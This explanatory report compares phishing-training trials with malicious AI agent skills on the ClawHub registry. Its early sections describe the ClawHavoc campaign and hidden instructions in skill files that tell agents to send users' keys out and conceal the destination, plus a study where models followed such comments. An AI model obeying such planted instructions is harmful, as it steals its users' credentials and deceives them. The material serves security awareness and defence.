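# Do anti-phishing training results predict whether people can spot malicious AI agent extensions?

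## What phishing, pretexting and agent extensions are

ClawHavoc was a malware campaign in early 2026 that targeted users of OpenClaw, an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, files and accounts on a person's behalf. Users can add abilities to OpenClaw by installing add-ons called skills, which other people write and publish on a site named ClawHub. Attackers published hundreds of skills there that looked useful but whose instructions led people to install password-stealing software.

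The trick is much like phishing, the deceptive email that organisations have trained staff to recognise for two decades. Large field trials have measured how much that training changes behaviour. It is less clear how far, if at all, their results apply to someone deciding whether to install a skill.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first detailed account was *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding.

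The listings offered what ClawHub's users were already looking for. The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools for tracking wallets or revealing what insiders were buying. Another 57 posed as tools for summarising or downloading YouTube videos, 34 as trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket, and 17 as links to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A further 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch users who mistyped its name.

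The documentation in these listings looked ordinary. In a report also titled *ClawHavoc*, Antiy CERT, the incident-response team of a Chinese antivirus company, described files of 500 to 700 lines on features, connections and use cases, which a language model had probably written. Under the heading "Prerequisites", users read that the skill would not work until they installed a helper program.

On Windows, the instructions told the user to download a ZIP archive from GitHub, open it with a password they supplied, and run the program inside. The password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the archive's contents. On a Mac, the user had to copy a line from a text-sharing site and paste it into Terminal, the window for typing commands. That line displayed an official-looking installer address while it decoded a second command, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script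 downloaded a program, removed the labels that macOS attaches to downloaded files, and ran it.

The Windows program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which its makers offer over Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Antiy CERT reports that it showed a fake dialog box asking for the computer's password. It could steal keychain passwords, saved browser data, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, documents, and SSH keys, which let developers log in to other machines.

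Three of the six skills outside the main campaign used much the same trick, with a fake "AuthTool" in place of the helper. The other three made no odd request. Two of them were working Polymarket tools, but a single hostile command around line 180 of the code ran whenever the user searched for a market. The third, a weather tool, copied the file where the agent stores its keys to paid services and sent it to an outside address.

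Other organisations counted different totals because they looked at different collections of skills on different days. On 4 February 2026, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, reported more than 230 malicious skills across ClawHub and GitHub in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). A day later, Antiy CERT counted 1,184 in ClawHub's whole history, including packages the site had already removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, with 677 coming from one account. Koi's count reached 824 on 16 February, by which time ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. In November, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). The later figures may well include skills from other attackers.

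None of these figures is a count of victims, and a good count is hard to find. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports about 247,000 installations but gives no source. Antiy CERT noted 14,285 downloads for 60 packages that were still online. A download is not an infection, though, and in March researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counter.

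The lure also remained in use after it was publicized. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, found two skills for users of the charting service TradingView, published on 17 May 2026, with the same kind of false prerequisite. This one led to a new server and a different password stealer.

### The vocabulary of phishing research

Phishing is sending deceptive messages meant to make the recipient click a link, hand over a password or run something harmful. A typical phishing email appears to come from the IT department, warns that a password expires today, and links to a copy of the company's login page. The story in the message is called the lure.

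Pretexting means inventing a role or situation that makes a harmful request seem normal, through any channel. A caller who claims to work for the help desk and asks an employee to read out a login code is pretexting. The ClawHavoc attackers were also pretexting when they listed malware as a prerequisite for their extensions. Such a request seems normal because software often does need other software to run, and a user who has set up a few AI tools has probably seen a dozen real prerequisites.

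Phishing and pretexting overlap because most phishing contains a pretext. ClawHavoc fits the definition of pretexting better, since its victims found the listing on ClawHub themselves instead of being sent a message. It most closely resembles ClickFix, a technique that spread from 2024 onwards, in which a web page shows visitors an error message and a command to paste to fix it. Antiy CERT and ThaiCERT both compared ClawHavoc to ClickFix.

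The remaining terms concern how organisations train and measure their staff. Suppose a hospital's security team sends 1,000 employees a harmless email about a missed parcel, with a link that records who clicks. This is simulated phishing, which an organisation sends to its own people to test or teach them. An employee who clicks immediately sees a page that points out the odd sender address and the false urgency of the text. Researchers call this embedded training, a lesson given right after the mistake.

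If 120 of the 1,000 click, the failure rate is 12 per cent. If 80 report the email to the security team, the reporting rate is 8 per cent. The two rates measure different things, because one person can click and then report, and most people in this example do neither. A low failure rate can also overstate how many people recognised the email as phishing, because anyone who never opened it counts as a success.

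### What an extension contains

An agent extension is a third-party add-on that gives an agent new abilities. Skills are one kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced them in October 2025, and they have since become an open standard, according to *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red.

A skill is a folder that usually contains a file named SKILL.md, plus optional scripts, reference documents and templates (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *SKILLLITE*). A skill for writing invoices might hold a page of instructions (ask for the client's name, look up the hourly rate, fill in the template), the template itself, and a short script that turns the result into a PDF. The agent loads the full instructions only when a task needs them.

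SKILL.md is written like a manual, and the agent follows its instructions, so a skill can be malicious without containing malicious code. In *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, 62 per cent of 6,637 malicious skills contained no malicious code and relied on plain-language instructions instead.

An MCP server is a running program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for listing and using tools. A calendar server might offer one tool that finds a free hour and another that creates an appointment, each with a name, a written description and a list of the inputs it needs. The language model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the server runs it, either on the user's computer or on someone else's. A malicious server can mislead the model through the tool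 descriptions or misuse whatever the agent sends it.

### Installation and access

Installing either kind takes a minute or two. To install a skill, a person finds it on a registry (a public site, such as ClawHub, that lists extensions for download), then runs one command or copies the skill's folder to where the agent looks for skills. To install an MCP server, the person adds a few lines to the agent's settings. These lines give either a command that starts the program or the web address of a remote server, often with a key to the account the server will use. Some applications replace these steps with a button.

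Sometimes an agent chooses which extensions to install. Silverfort researchers used the flaw they had found in ClawHub's download counter to push their own test skill, which posed as an Outlook connector, to the top of the rankings. Tencent reports that OpenClaw agents that picked their own tools favoured the most downloaded ones. These agents could therefore install such a skill without anyone having looked at the listing.

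An installed skill's abilities depend mostly on what the user has already allowed the agent to do. According to Antiy CERT, agents are usually allowed to run terminal commands, read and change files, and hold the keys to services such as GitHub and Google Workspace. Koi adds email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes. The skill inherits all of this access. Unit 42 found no isolation between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. Any email it sends comes from the user's real address. An MCP server on the user's machine normally runs with the user's permissions too, while a remote one gets what the agent sends it and any account access the user has granted.

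An extension can also be harmless when installed and turn malicious in a later update. This change after approval is called a "rug pull". Unit 42 described a skill called money-radar that got a similar effect without an update. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of financial products and referral links from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the agent's advice at any time by editing the list.

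The person installing a skill may not see everything the agent reads, either. VirusTotal found four skills named api-helper that offered help with connecting to other services. SKILL.md had an HTML comment halfway through. Browsers don't display these comments, so someone reading the listing in a browser would not have seen it. But the agent loads the raw file, and the comment contained instructions for the agent to send all the keys and access tokens it could find to an outside address, and to keep that address from the user. A hidden instruction is text like this, which the agent reads and follows but the person installing the skill does not normally see.

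Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, in *When Skills Lie*. The user asked only for some code to be formatted. Both models behaved normally with a clean skill, but when a hidden comment was added to the skill, both proposed actions such as inspecting where programs store passwords. The test counted proposed actions whether or not they ran. The researchers report only one outcome per model and condition, so the results show that the method can work but not how often. Attackers have rarely used it so far. VirusTotal found hidden text in only 90 of its 6,637 malicious skills. In most of the others, a reader who opened the files could have seen the harmful part, though perhaps without recognising it.

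### Three answers

No published trial appears to have trained people to detect malicious extensions and then tested whether they could. Any argument from phishing results to extensions is therefore an inference that depends on transfer, which means using what someone learned about one kind of deception against another. People who know both fields could reasonably draw any of three conclusions.

One view is that training will do as little against malicious extensions as it has done against phishing emails, so safety has to come from technical defaults, meaning protections that work unless someone switches them off. This view extrapolates from the phishing trials and does not seem to have a clear advocate among people who study malicious skills. Another view is that better training would help. Tencent assumes this in its user checklist, where it tells people to look up the author, compare the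 permissions with the purpose, and distrust unfamiliar web addresses. A third view is that installing a tool may be too different a decision for phishing results to predict much about it. Antiy CERT comes closest to this view when it observes that engineers who are wary of a suspicious email lower their guard among developer tools.

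## The case against training: trials that found little or no effect

The view that training will do little against malicious extensions is based mainly on four field trials of phishing training. In each trial, an organisation randomly chose which employees got anti-phishing lessons, sent everyone simulated phishing emails and counted the clicks. The lessons slightly reduced clicking in one trial and made no measurable difference in two. In the fourth, employees who got the lessons clicked more often than those who did not.

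### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest of the four trials, which covered 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff. The hospital sent them eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing between January and October 2023. In each round, each person received one of ten emails and failed if they clicked its link.

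What they saw next depended on their group. The hospital had placed each employee at random in one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people, where they stayed for the whole trial. People in the control group saw a "404" error page, as if the link were broken, and read nothing about phishing. The other four groups each had their own lesson:

- a static page of general tips, such as hovering over a link before clicking
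- an interactive lesson, with questions about the warning signs in a sample phishing email
- a static page that marked the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for
- an interactive lesson built around that same email

Staff in the lesson groups failed less often than the control group, by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the ten emails. After adjusting for the email, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to about 14 per cent). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the benefit, but it was small, and none of the four training formats did best throughout.

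The hospital also required every employee to take an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes largely about phishing and similar tricks. Earlier studies had found that people's scores on security quizzes rise after such a course and fall back within months. At the hospital, however, staff fresh from the course clicked no less than staff who had taken it ten months earlier. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998, which is essentially no effect, and people who were overdue for the course did about as well as people who had finished it that month. Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison can't rule out a benefit that never fades.

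In the first month, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked on a phishing email. By the eighth month, 56 per cent had clicked at least once and 26 per cent at least twice. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and then fell for the eighth. Ho and colleagues concluded that training programmes in their present form are "unlikely to offer significant practical value in reducing phishing risks".

### Weak and strong lures

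The choice of phishing email affected failure rates far more than the training did. Overall failure rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for the least effective email to 30.8 per cent for the most effective. The table gives the rate in the control group and the lowest and highest rates among the four lesson groups.

| Email | What it told the recipient | Control group | Lesson groups |
|---|---|---|---|
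| Outlook password | IT has suspended your account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | Hackers have stolen your password | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Open enrolment | It is nearly time to choose your benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Shared document | Someone has shared a file with you | 9.6% | 6.4–7.5% |
| Medical document | A doctor has sent a file for prompt review | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| DocuSign | A document awaits your review | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
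| Building evacuation | You must sign the new evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | You have a speeding fine to pay | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | There is a new dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | The rules on vacation and sick leave have changed | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The failure rate for the "Login account" email was 3.44 per cent in the control group and about 1.1 per cent in the lesson groups, a reduction of two thirds. Training had no visible effect on the "Vacation policy" email, which about three in ten people clicked whether or not they had been in a lesson group. Per thousand recipients, training prevented about 23 clicks on the first email and perhaps 3 on the second, which some 300 people still clicked.

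One possible reason is that a message about a stolen password is typical phishing, with a threat and a demand for quick action, which are among the signs the lessons listed. A notice about vacation rules reads like ordinary office mail. But training gained about three points on the dress code and evacuation emails, even though they also looked like office mail, and nothing on the Outlook email, even though it looked like typical phishing. The Outlook result is less certain because only about a thousand people per group received that email, and the control group's rate is based on about 16 clicks.

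An attacker can choose the stronger lure and often needs only one person to fall for it. Suppose 100 employees each have an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is above 99.9 per cent, and it stays above that level if training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points. If the attacker writes to only five people, the same training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 41 to 35 per cent.

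The malicious skills on ClawHub probably belong with the stronger lures, because their prerequisites look ordinary. This judgement rests only on their resemblance to those lures, since there is no good count of the skills' victims.

### Why a control group matters

Differences between lures can also make a useless programme look successful. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the stolen-password email in June, with no lessons in between, the control group's results suggest that the failure rate would have dropped from 31 to about 3 per cent. Ho and colleagues raise this objection to earlier workplace studies that found falling failure rates but had no untrained group for comparison.

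Comparing people who have had a lesson with colleagues who have not is also unreliable, because embedded training goes only to those who click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and so landed on the lesson page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. A naive comparison would therefore suggest that the lesson more than doubled the risk of clicking.

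A common statistical remedy compares each person only with themselves at other times. On the same records, it gives the opposite result, and a click followed by a lesson appears to lower the chance of the next click by almost nine percentage points. Hydari and colleagues also reject this result, which they attribute to a known distortion in short series of records. Someone who clicked on one email out of ten did not click on the other nine, so their record seems to improve after the click even if they learned nothing.

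Their own method, which tries to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of the click and lesson, suggests that a click with its lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This estimate can't isolate the effect of the lesson, because everyone who clicked saw one. The San Diego study provides the missing comparison, since some employees there landed on an error page instead.

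### How much training people received

In a typical round of the hospital trial, about 10 per cent of staff clicked the link in the simulated phishing email, which opened a lesson. They finished the lesson and clicked a button to acknowledge it in 24 per cent of cases. At those rates, a monthly exercise sent to all staff delivers a complete lesson to a little over 2 per cent of them.

Repeating the training also led to few completed lessons. Over eight months, the four lesson groups, about 15,800 people, opened 15,332 lessons. If they finished 24 per cent of them, they completed roughly 3,700, or fewer than one for every four employees. Some people finished more than one, so the share who ever completed a lesson was lower still.

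Most employees who did not finish a lesson left almost immediately, and over half of all lessons lasted less than ten seconds. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 per cent were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though browsers that block scripts may account for some of those. The general interactive lesson had the lowest completion rate, at 15.6 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for the general static page. Ho and colleagues think employees probably leave because they treat security as secondary to their work. Boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to be the cause, since people finished 23 per cent of first lessons and 24 per cent of later ones.

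The trial compared everyone in the lesson groups with everyone in the control group, so the 1.7-point average includes thousands of people in the lesson groups who never clicked and so never saw a lesson. UC San Diego's news article *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* incorrectly describes this as a comparison between employees who completed the training and employees who did not. If the whole benefit came from people who saw a lesson, the effect on them was several times larger than 1.7 points. The trial is therefore strong evidence about the effect of embedded training across a whole workforce, but weaker evidence about the effect of a lesson on a person who reads it.

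An earlier trial had the same problem. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three simulated phishing emails over seven months of 2011 to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. Clickers in the control group were told only that they had fallen for a phishing email. Clickers in the other groups saw a page explaining the warning signs, in one of four versions that stressed either gain or loss, to themselves or to their colleagues.

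Sixty per cent of participants clicked on the first email, which was about changes to their timecard. Among them, 34 per cent of those shown the lesson clicked on the second email, compared with 36 per cent of those shown only the notice. The wording of the lesson made no difference. Across the whole sample, clicking fell from 60 to 32 per cent between the two emails, a drop that could have been mistaken for an effect of the training if there had been no control group.

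The result is less conclusive than it looks. Only 173 people in the control group had clicked on the first email, so the data fit anything from a benefit of about ten points to a harm of about five. The trial also compared a lesson with a notice, which may itself have made people more careful.

Caputo and colleagues give more evidence on why the lesson might have failed. Many people had the page open too briefly to read it. Several took it for part of the attack, and one said they had "killed the process using Task Manager". In interviews, most people who had clicked on all three emails remembered that a page had popped up, but almost none remembered what it said. Eleven per cent of participants clicked on all three emails and 22 per cent clicked on none, whatever page they had seen.

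### People who finished the lesson

One result from San Diego seems to favour training. Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19 per cent lower odds of later failing than those who had completed none. That would lower a 10 per cent chance of clicking to about 8 per cent.

The hospital assigned people to lessons at random, but employees decided whether to finish them. Those who answered a page of security questions in the middle of a shift may already have been more careful, and might have clicked less often without any lesson. This self-selection could produce the whole 19 per cent.

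Ho and colleagues reply that if careful people are the ones who finish, then people who finished the static lessons should also have clicked less. Instead, their odds of failing were 6 per cent higher than those of non-finishers, a difference small enough to be chance. This argument has some force, but the interactive lessons took more effort to finish. People had to answer every question rather than just scroll down and click a button, which would screen out careless people more thoroughly. Ho and colleagues accept that selection may explain the result.

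Selection could explain the apparent harm from static training as well as the apparent benefit from interactive training. Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing, but only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several lessons. The analysis adjusts for the number of earlier failures, which removes some of this bias but perhaps not all of it.

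In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested compulsory anti-phishing lessons as part of a six-week study of 4,554 employees at one company. The lessons brought no significant improvement among the employees most prone to falling for phishing.

The study did find that ordinary embedded training reduced later failures compared with a control group. But a message that warned of consequences and taught nothing about phishing worked just as well. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists, since few people read the lesson and even the most susceptible found little new in it. The effect of a reminder may wear off, and six weeks is too short to tell whether it does.

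### The trial in which training backfired

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) had earlier reported a worse result from a longer trial. The trial ran for 15 months from July 2019 at a company of more than 56,000 people that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company picked 14,733 employees at random and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails over that period.

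Half of these employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment. The other half never saw this page. It explained the test, pointed out the clues they had missed, and offered a video, quizzes and further reading. A specialist firm had designed the page following recommended practices, and employees could close it at any time.

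The half of participants with training clicked 3,593 times, and the half without clicked 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1 and 5.2 per cent. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, with 2,730 in the half with training and 2,155 in the half without.

The two halves did not differ until a person fell for a first email, so any effect of the training page should appear among people who fell for a second. More people clicked on two or more emails in the training half (801) than in the other half (647). The researchers wrote that "this particular way of delivering voluntary training does not work".

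Lain and colleagues suggest that the training made people less careful by giving them a false sense of security. After the trial, they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This evidence is weak because it comes from part of a small group of volunteers, and nobody checked whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

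The harm in this trial was about one percentage point, and the benefit in San Diego was under two. Both results are statistically solid, and the organisations, emails and lesson pages all differed. Most likely, the effect of a lesson page is close to zero, and local details determine whether it is slightly helpful or slightly harmful. This one company's result does not show that training generally makes people easier to fool.

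### A course that everyone completed

The weak results so far could be due to lessons that hardly anyone read. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied a format that avoids this problem. Employees at an American financial technology company took a compulsory course and received a simulated phishing email within the following three months. One group of 6,023 people watched videos and took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same, then practised identifying what was wrong with sample phishing emails. The analysis included only people who had completed their assigned training, about 89 per cent of the total.

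The courses made no detectable difference. Of the trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the control group. Adding practice exercises to the videos did not help either. The click rate was 10.4 per cent with the exercises and 10.6 per cent without them.

The trial's weakness is its control group of only 462 people. The company needed most of its staff to take the annual course for regulatory reasons, so it could leave only a few untrained until the trial was over. The control group's click rate of 9.8 per cent represents about 45 clicks, so the margin of error on the difference between trained and untrained staff is nearly three percentage points either way. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from training, but it was too small to rule out a gain of 1.7 points, like the one in San Diego.

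The small control group also makes one exception hard to interpret. On the hardest emails, training seemed to lower the failure rate by nine or ten points relative to its effect on the easiest ones. If the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one. Rozema and Davis treat the pattern as a possible benefit but still conclude that training had no overall effect.

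Early results from the same project had suggested that training worked. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster based on about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that "Training has an impact!" and that interactive training had raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37 per cent over the control group. In the full trial, the reporting rate was 9.9 per cent after interactive training and 8.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

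### What the trials leave open

All four trials mainly measured clicks, which don't always lead to a breach. Some attacks succeed as soon as a person opens a link, but many also need a password or a download. How often people go that far varies widely. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied in 2022, 73 per cent of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action. That figure is high partly because the company could not record people who opened an attachment and then stopped. At the university in Hydari and colleagues' study, 12.5 per cent of emails drew a click, and where an email led to a login form, 3 per cent of recipients filled it in.

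Training might therefore stop people from entering their passwords even if it does not stop them from clicking. Ho and colleagues did not measure this, but Lain and colleagues did, and found that the trained half did worse on this measure too. None of the trials tracked whether trained employees caused fewer real security incidents.

The control groups had also received some training. In San Diego and Washington, everyone took an annual security course. The company in the 2022 trial already ran phishing exercises, and its employees knew that a test might come. These trials therefore measured the effect of one more lesson on people who had heard the warning many times, not the effect of a first warning. This matters for agent extensions because many people who install skills have probably never heard that a skill can be malicious. A first lesson could tell them something new, whereas the most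 susceptible employees in the 2024 study said they learned nothing new from their phishing lessons.

Each trial tested the kind of training organisations commonly use, with web pages, videos and quizzes that people take alone between other tasks. Ho and colleagues say they cannot rule out much better results from a very different method, such as a live instructor who explains to each person what they misunderstood. They add that any such method would have to be affordable for a workforce of thousands.

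## The case for better training

Supporters of training can accept the results of all four trials but object that they tested a weak kind of training. In three of them, only people who clicked saw a lesson, and in San Diego and Washington many closed it too soon to have read it. The next simulated email often came a month or more later. On this view, training would do more if it reached more people, held their attention and came shortly before they needed it. Several experiments have tried some of these changes.

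### Feedback for people who did not click

*Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with about 11,000 employees of a large health company in Florida. Each employee received two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart. Between the two emails, a randomly chosen group got feedback on how they had handled the first one, while the control group got none.

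The feedback depended on what the person had done. People who fell for the first email immediately saw a web page saying it was a test, with tips for next time and a request to report suspicious messages. A week later, the security team emailed people who had neither fallen for it nor reported it, congratulating them on not being caught and stressing that reporting matters. Everyone who had reported the first email got the same thank-you message, so the experiment has no comparison group for them.

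Among people who fell for the first email, 50 per cent of the control group also fell for the second, compared with 40 per cent of those who got feedback. Among people who had ignored the first email, the figures were 22 and 20 per cent. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Feedback also raised the reporting rate among those who had ignored the first email from 7 to 10 per cent. The company ran the experiment three times between July 2021 and March 2022, with different emails and staff each time. The effects were in the same direction in all three runs, though not all were statistically significant on their own.

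The ten-point drop in Florida covers only the employees who fell for the first email, about 9 per cent of the total, so it isn't comparable with San Diego's 1.7 points, which is an average over the whole workforce. For every 1,000 employees in Florida, feedback prevented about 9 failures among the 90 or so who had fallen for the first email and about 16 among the 800 who had ignored it. That is a drop of 2.5 percentage points across the workforce, only a little better than in San Diego. Most of the gain came from a short email to people who had not clicked, whom embedded training never reaches.

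The experiment ended with the second email, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted longer than two weeks. It also can't show that feedback has to be immediate, because nobody who fell for the first email got the feedback page after a delay instead. Bender and colleagues say they do not know why the feedback worked. People may have learned something, worried about being caught again, or become more careful once they knew someone was watching.

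### A year of compulsory lessons

A longer study seems to show that the benefits of training can last. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed just over 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European holding company through 2024. Each person received up to ten simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted personal information had to complete a short lesson before returning to work, so they could not just close the page as people did in San Diego.

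In January, before the lessons began, 8.5 per cent of the emails led to an unsafe action. The rate fell to 2.8 per cent in August and averaged 4.2 per cent over the last three months of the year, about half the January rate.

However, the study had no untrained control group, so the fall could be due to less tempting emails later in the year. The researchers used 31 different emails, with success rates from zero to 36 per cent. The low point also came in August, when many employees were on holiday and not reading their email.

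Tóth and colleagues also write that employees who failed a test and took the lesson were 70 per cent less likely to repeat the mistake. This claim is based on about 70 per cent of people who fell for one email not falling for another, which is not a comparison with untrained people. Over the year, 5.1 per cent of emails succeeded. If each of ten emails had that chance of fooling any given person, and nobody learned anything, 78 per cent of the people who fell for one email would never fall for another. Some people are easier to fool than others, which would lower that figure, so 70 per cent is about what we would expect if the lesson had no effect.

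The results for new employees are harder to dismiss. During hiring periods, they made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce but accounted for about 25 per cent of unsafe actions, so they failed roughly three times as often as their colleagues. An effective programme would produce this pattern, since newcomers had received the least training. But newcomers also don't yet know what their employer's normal emails look like, and several of the more successful simulations imitated notices from HR. All of them had to score at least eight out of ten on a security quiz before they could use the company's internal systems, but passing it evidently did not protect them very well.

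Companies that sell training report even larger reductions, from data with the same weakness. KnowBe4 (2026) announced in July that a year of its training reduces susceptibility to phishing by 79 per cent, while its blog post about the same research, *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), put the reduction at 87 per cent. Both give failure rates of 33.2 per cent before training, 20.1 per cent within 90 days and 4.2 per cent after a year. The 79 per cent figure measures the fall from the 90-day rate, not from the rate before training. The previous edition, KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), describes the method as a comparison of click rates before and after training, and mentions neither an untrained group nor how difficult the emails were. Among untrained staff in San Diego, the choice of lure alone made a difference as large as the improvement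 KnowBe4 reports. The one-year figure also excludes customers who gave up on the training within the year. Failure rates may well have fallen as far as KnowBe4 reports, but its data can't show how much of the fall was due to training, and the annual course that made no measurable difference in San Diego used KnowBe4's own material.

### Attention or knowledge

In the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues, a warning helped as much as a lesson, which is the best clue to why feedback might work. Employees of a Swiss company each received three simulated emails that led to a fake login page. The researchers randomly divided them into nine groups, which differed in what happened after a failure and in whether the company offered a reward for reporting. For four of the groups, the table shows how many of the people who submitted login details at least once did so again.

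| What happened after a failure | People | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Submitted details twice | Submitted details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 127 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page at once | 151 | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next day | 146 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email the next day | 136 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

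The warning email, which also went to the employee's manager, said that anyone who failed again would have to take a course. People who received it clicked and submitted their details less often than the control group, whereas the immediate lesson reduced only submissions. The lesson's result is based on few people, since ten employees in the control group (7.9 per cent) submitted their details, compared with one in the lesson group (0.7 per cent).

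Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention, even when they know what to look for. They interviewed 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Those who had skipped the lesson page were busy, or closed it once they realised the email had been a test. One of the few who had read it, and who had fallen for all three emails, described its contents as "all the rules you know". Others said they worked through their inbox too quickly to think about phishing. They valued the occasional reminder that it exists.

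The study never tested a reminder on its own, though. Each group that heard about its mistakes also got either a lesson or a threat, and the copy to the manager may have done more than the reminder. Bender and colleagues describe an older experiment at a manufacturing company which suggests that threats can be powerful. Employees who fell for a simulated email got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost network access, had to write an explanation and were told that their annual review might suffer. Their failure rate on the next email was 25 percentage points lower than that of employees who weren't punished. Few employers would want to treat their staff this way. CREST's *Phishing your staff* describes an experiment in which brief messages, compulsory courses and loss of pay all improved behaviour compared with a control group, but the compulsory courses and the punishments also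 had harmful side effects.

If the problem is attention, forcing people to read a lesson should not help much, and the evidence that compulsory lessons work is poor. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a 2019 study in which more than 5,400 employees of an American healthcare organisation were sent 20 simulated phishing emails. After the fifteenth email, everyone who had clicked on at least five had to take a course, but the course made no substantial difference to how often they clicked afterwards. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed, people who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page were slightly more likely to click next time than people who left within ten seconds. Because people chose how long to stay, the comparison does not show that reading did harm, but it gives no sign that reading helped.

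There is some evidence that people can learn to pay attention. Hydari and colleagues list an experiment, published in 2017, in which Jensen and colleagues compared the usual lists of warning signs with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and consider what they are being asked to do. The mindfulness training worked better than either the lists or no training.

Attention also fades, which may help explain why the trials disagree. In Florida and in the 2024 Swiss study, the next test usually came within a few weeks of the feedback, and both found a benefit. San Diego tested people about once a month and found a small benefit. The Washington trial and the 2022 Swiss trial spaced their emails further apart and found no benefit or slight harm. Lain and colleagues suggest that the gaps in those two trials were too long for a reminder's effect to last. This explanation is plausible,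 but the trials differed in many other ways, so it is unproven. It also doesn't fit well with one result from San Diego, where people who had just finished the annual course did no better than people who had taken it months earlier.

*An Organizational Field Experiment on Phishing and Cybersecurity Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Hobbensiefken, Balk and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment, in which 400 employees were divided into groups that received training, regular reports of recent phishing incidents, both or neither. The reports made people less susceptible at first, but the effect shrank over time. Phishing-specific training also helped, while general security training had no immediate effect. Surprisingly, people who got both training and reports did not improve significantly, but this could be due to chance because the 400 employees were spread over four groups.

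The next-day lesson in the Swiss study did at least as well as the immediate one, which fits poorly with the theory behind embedded training that people learn best right after a mistake. But people who got the next-day lesson also had a week to complete it and a supervisor who checked that they did, and the difference between the two groups could be chance. Still, giving a lesson soon before the next decision may matter more than giving it soon after the last mistake.

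### Knowing more and doing the same

If people already know the rules, training could raise their test scores without changing what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on this. It is a Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies on security training in general, including training about phishing.

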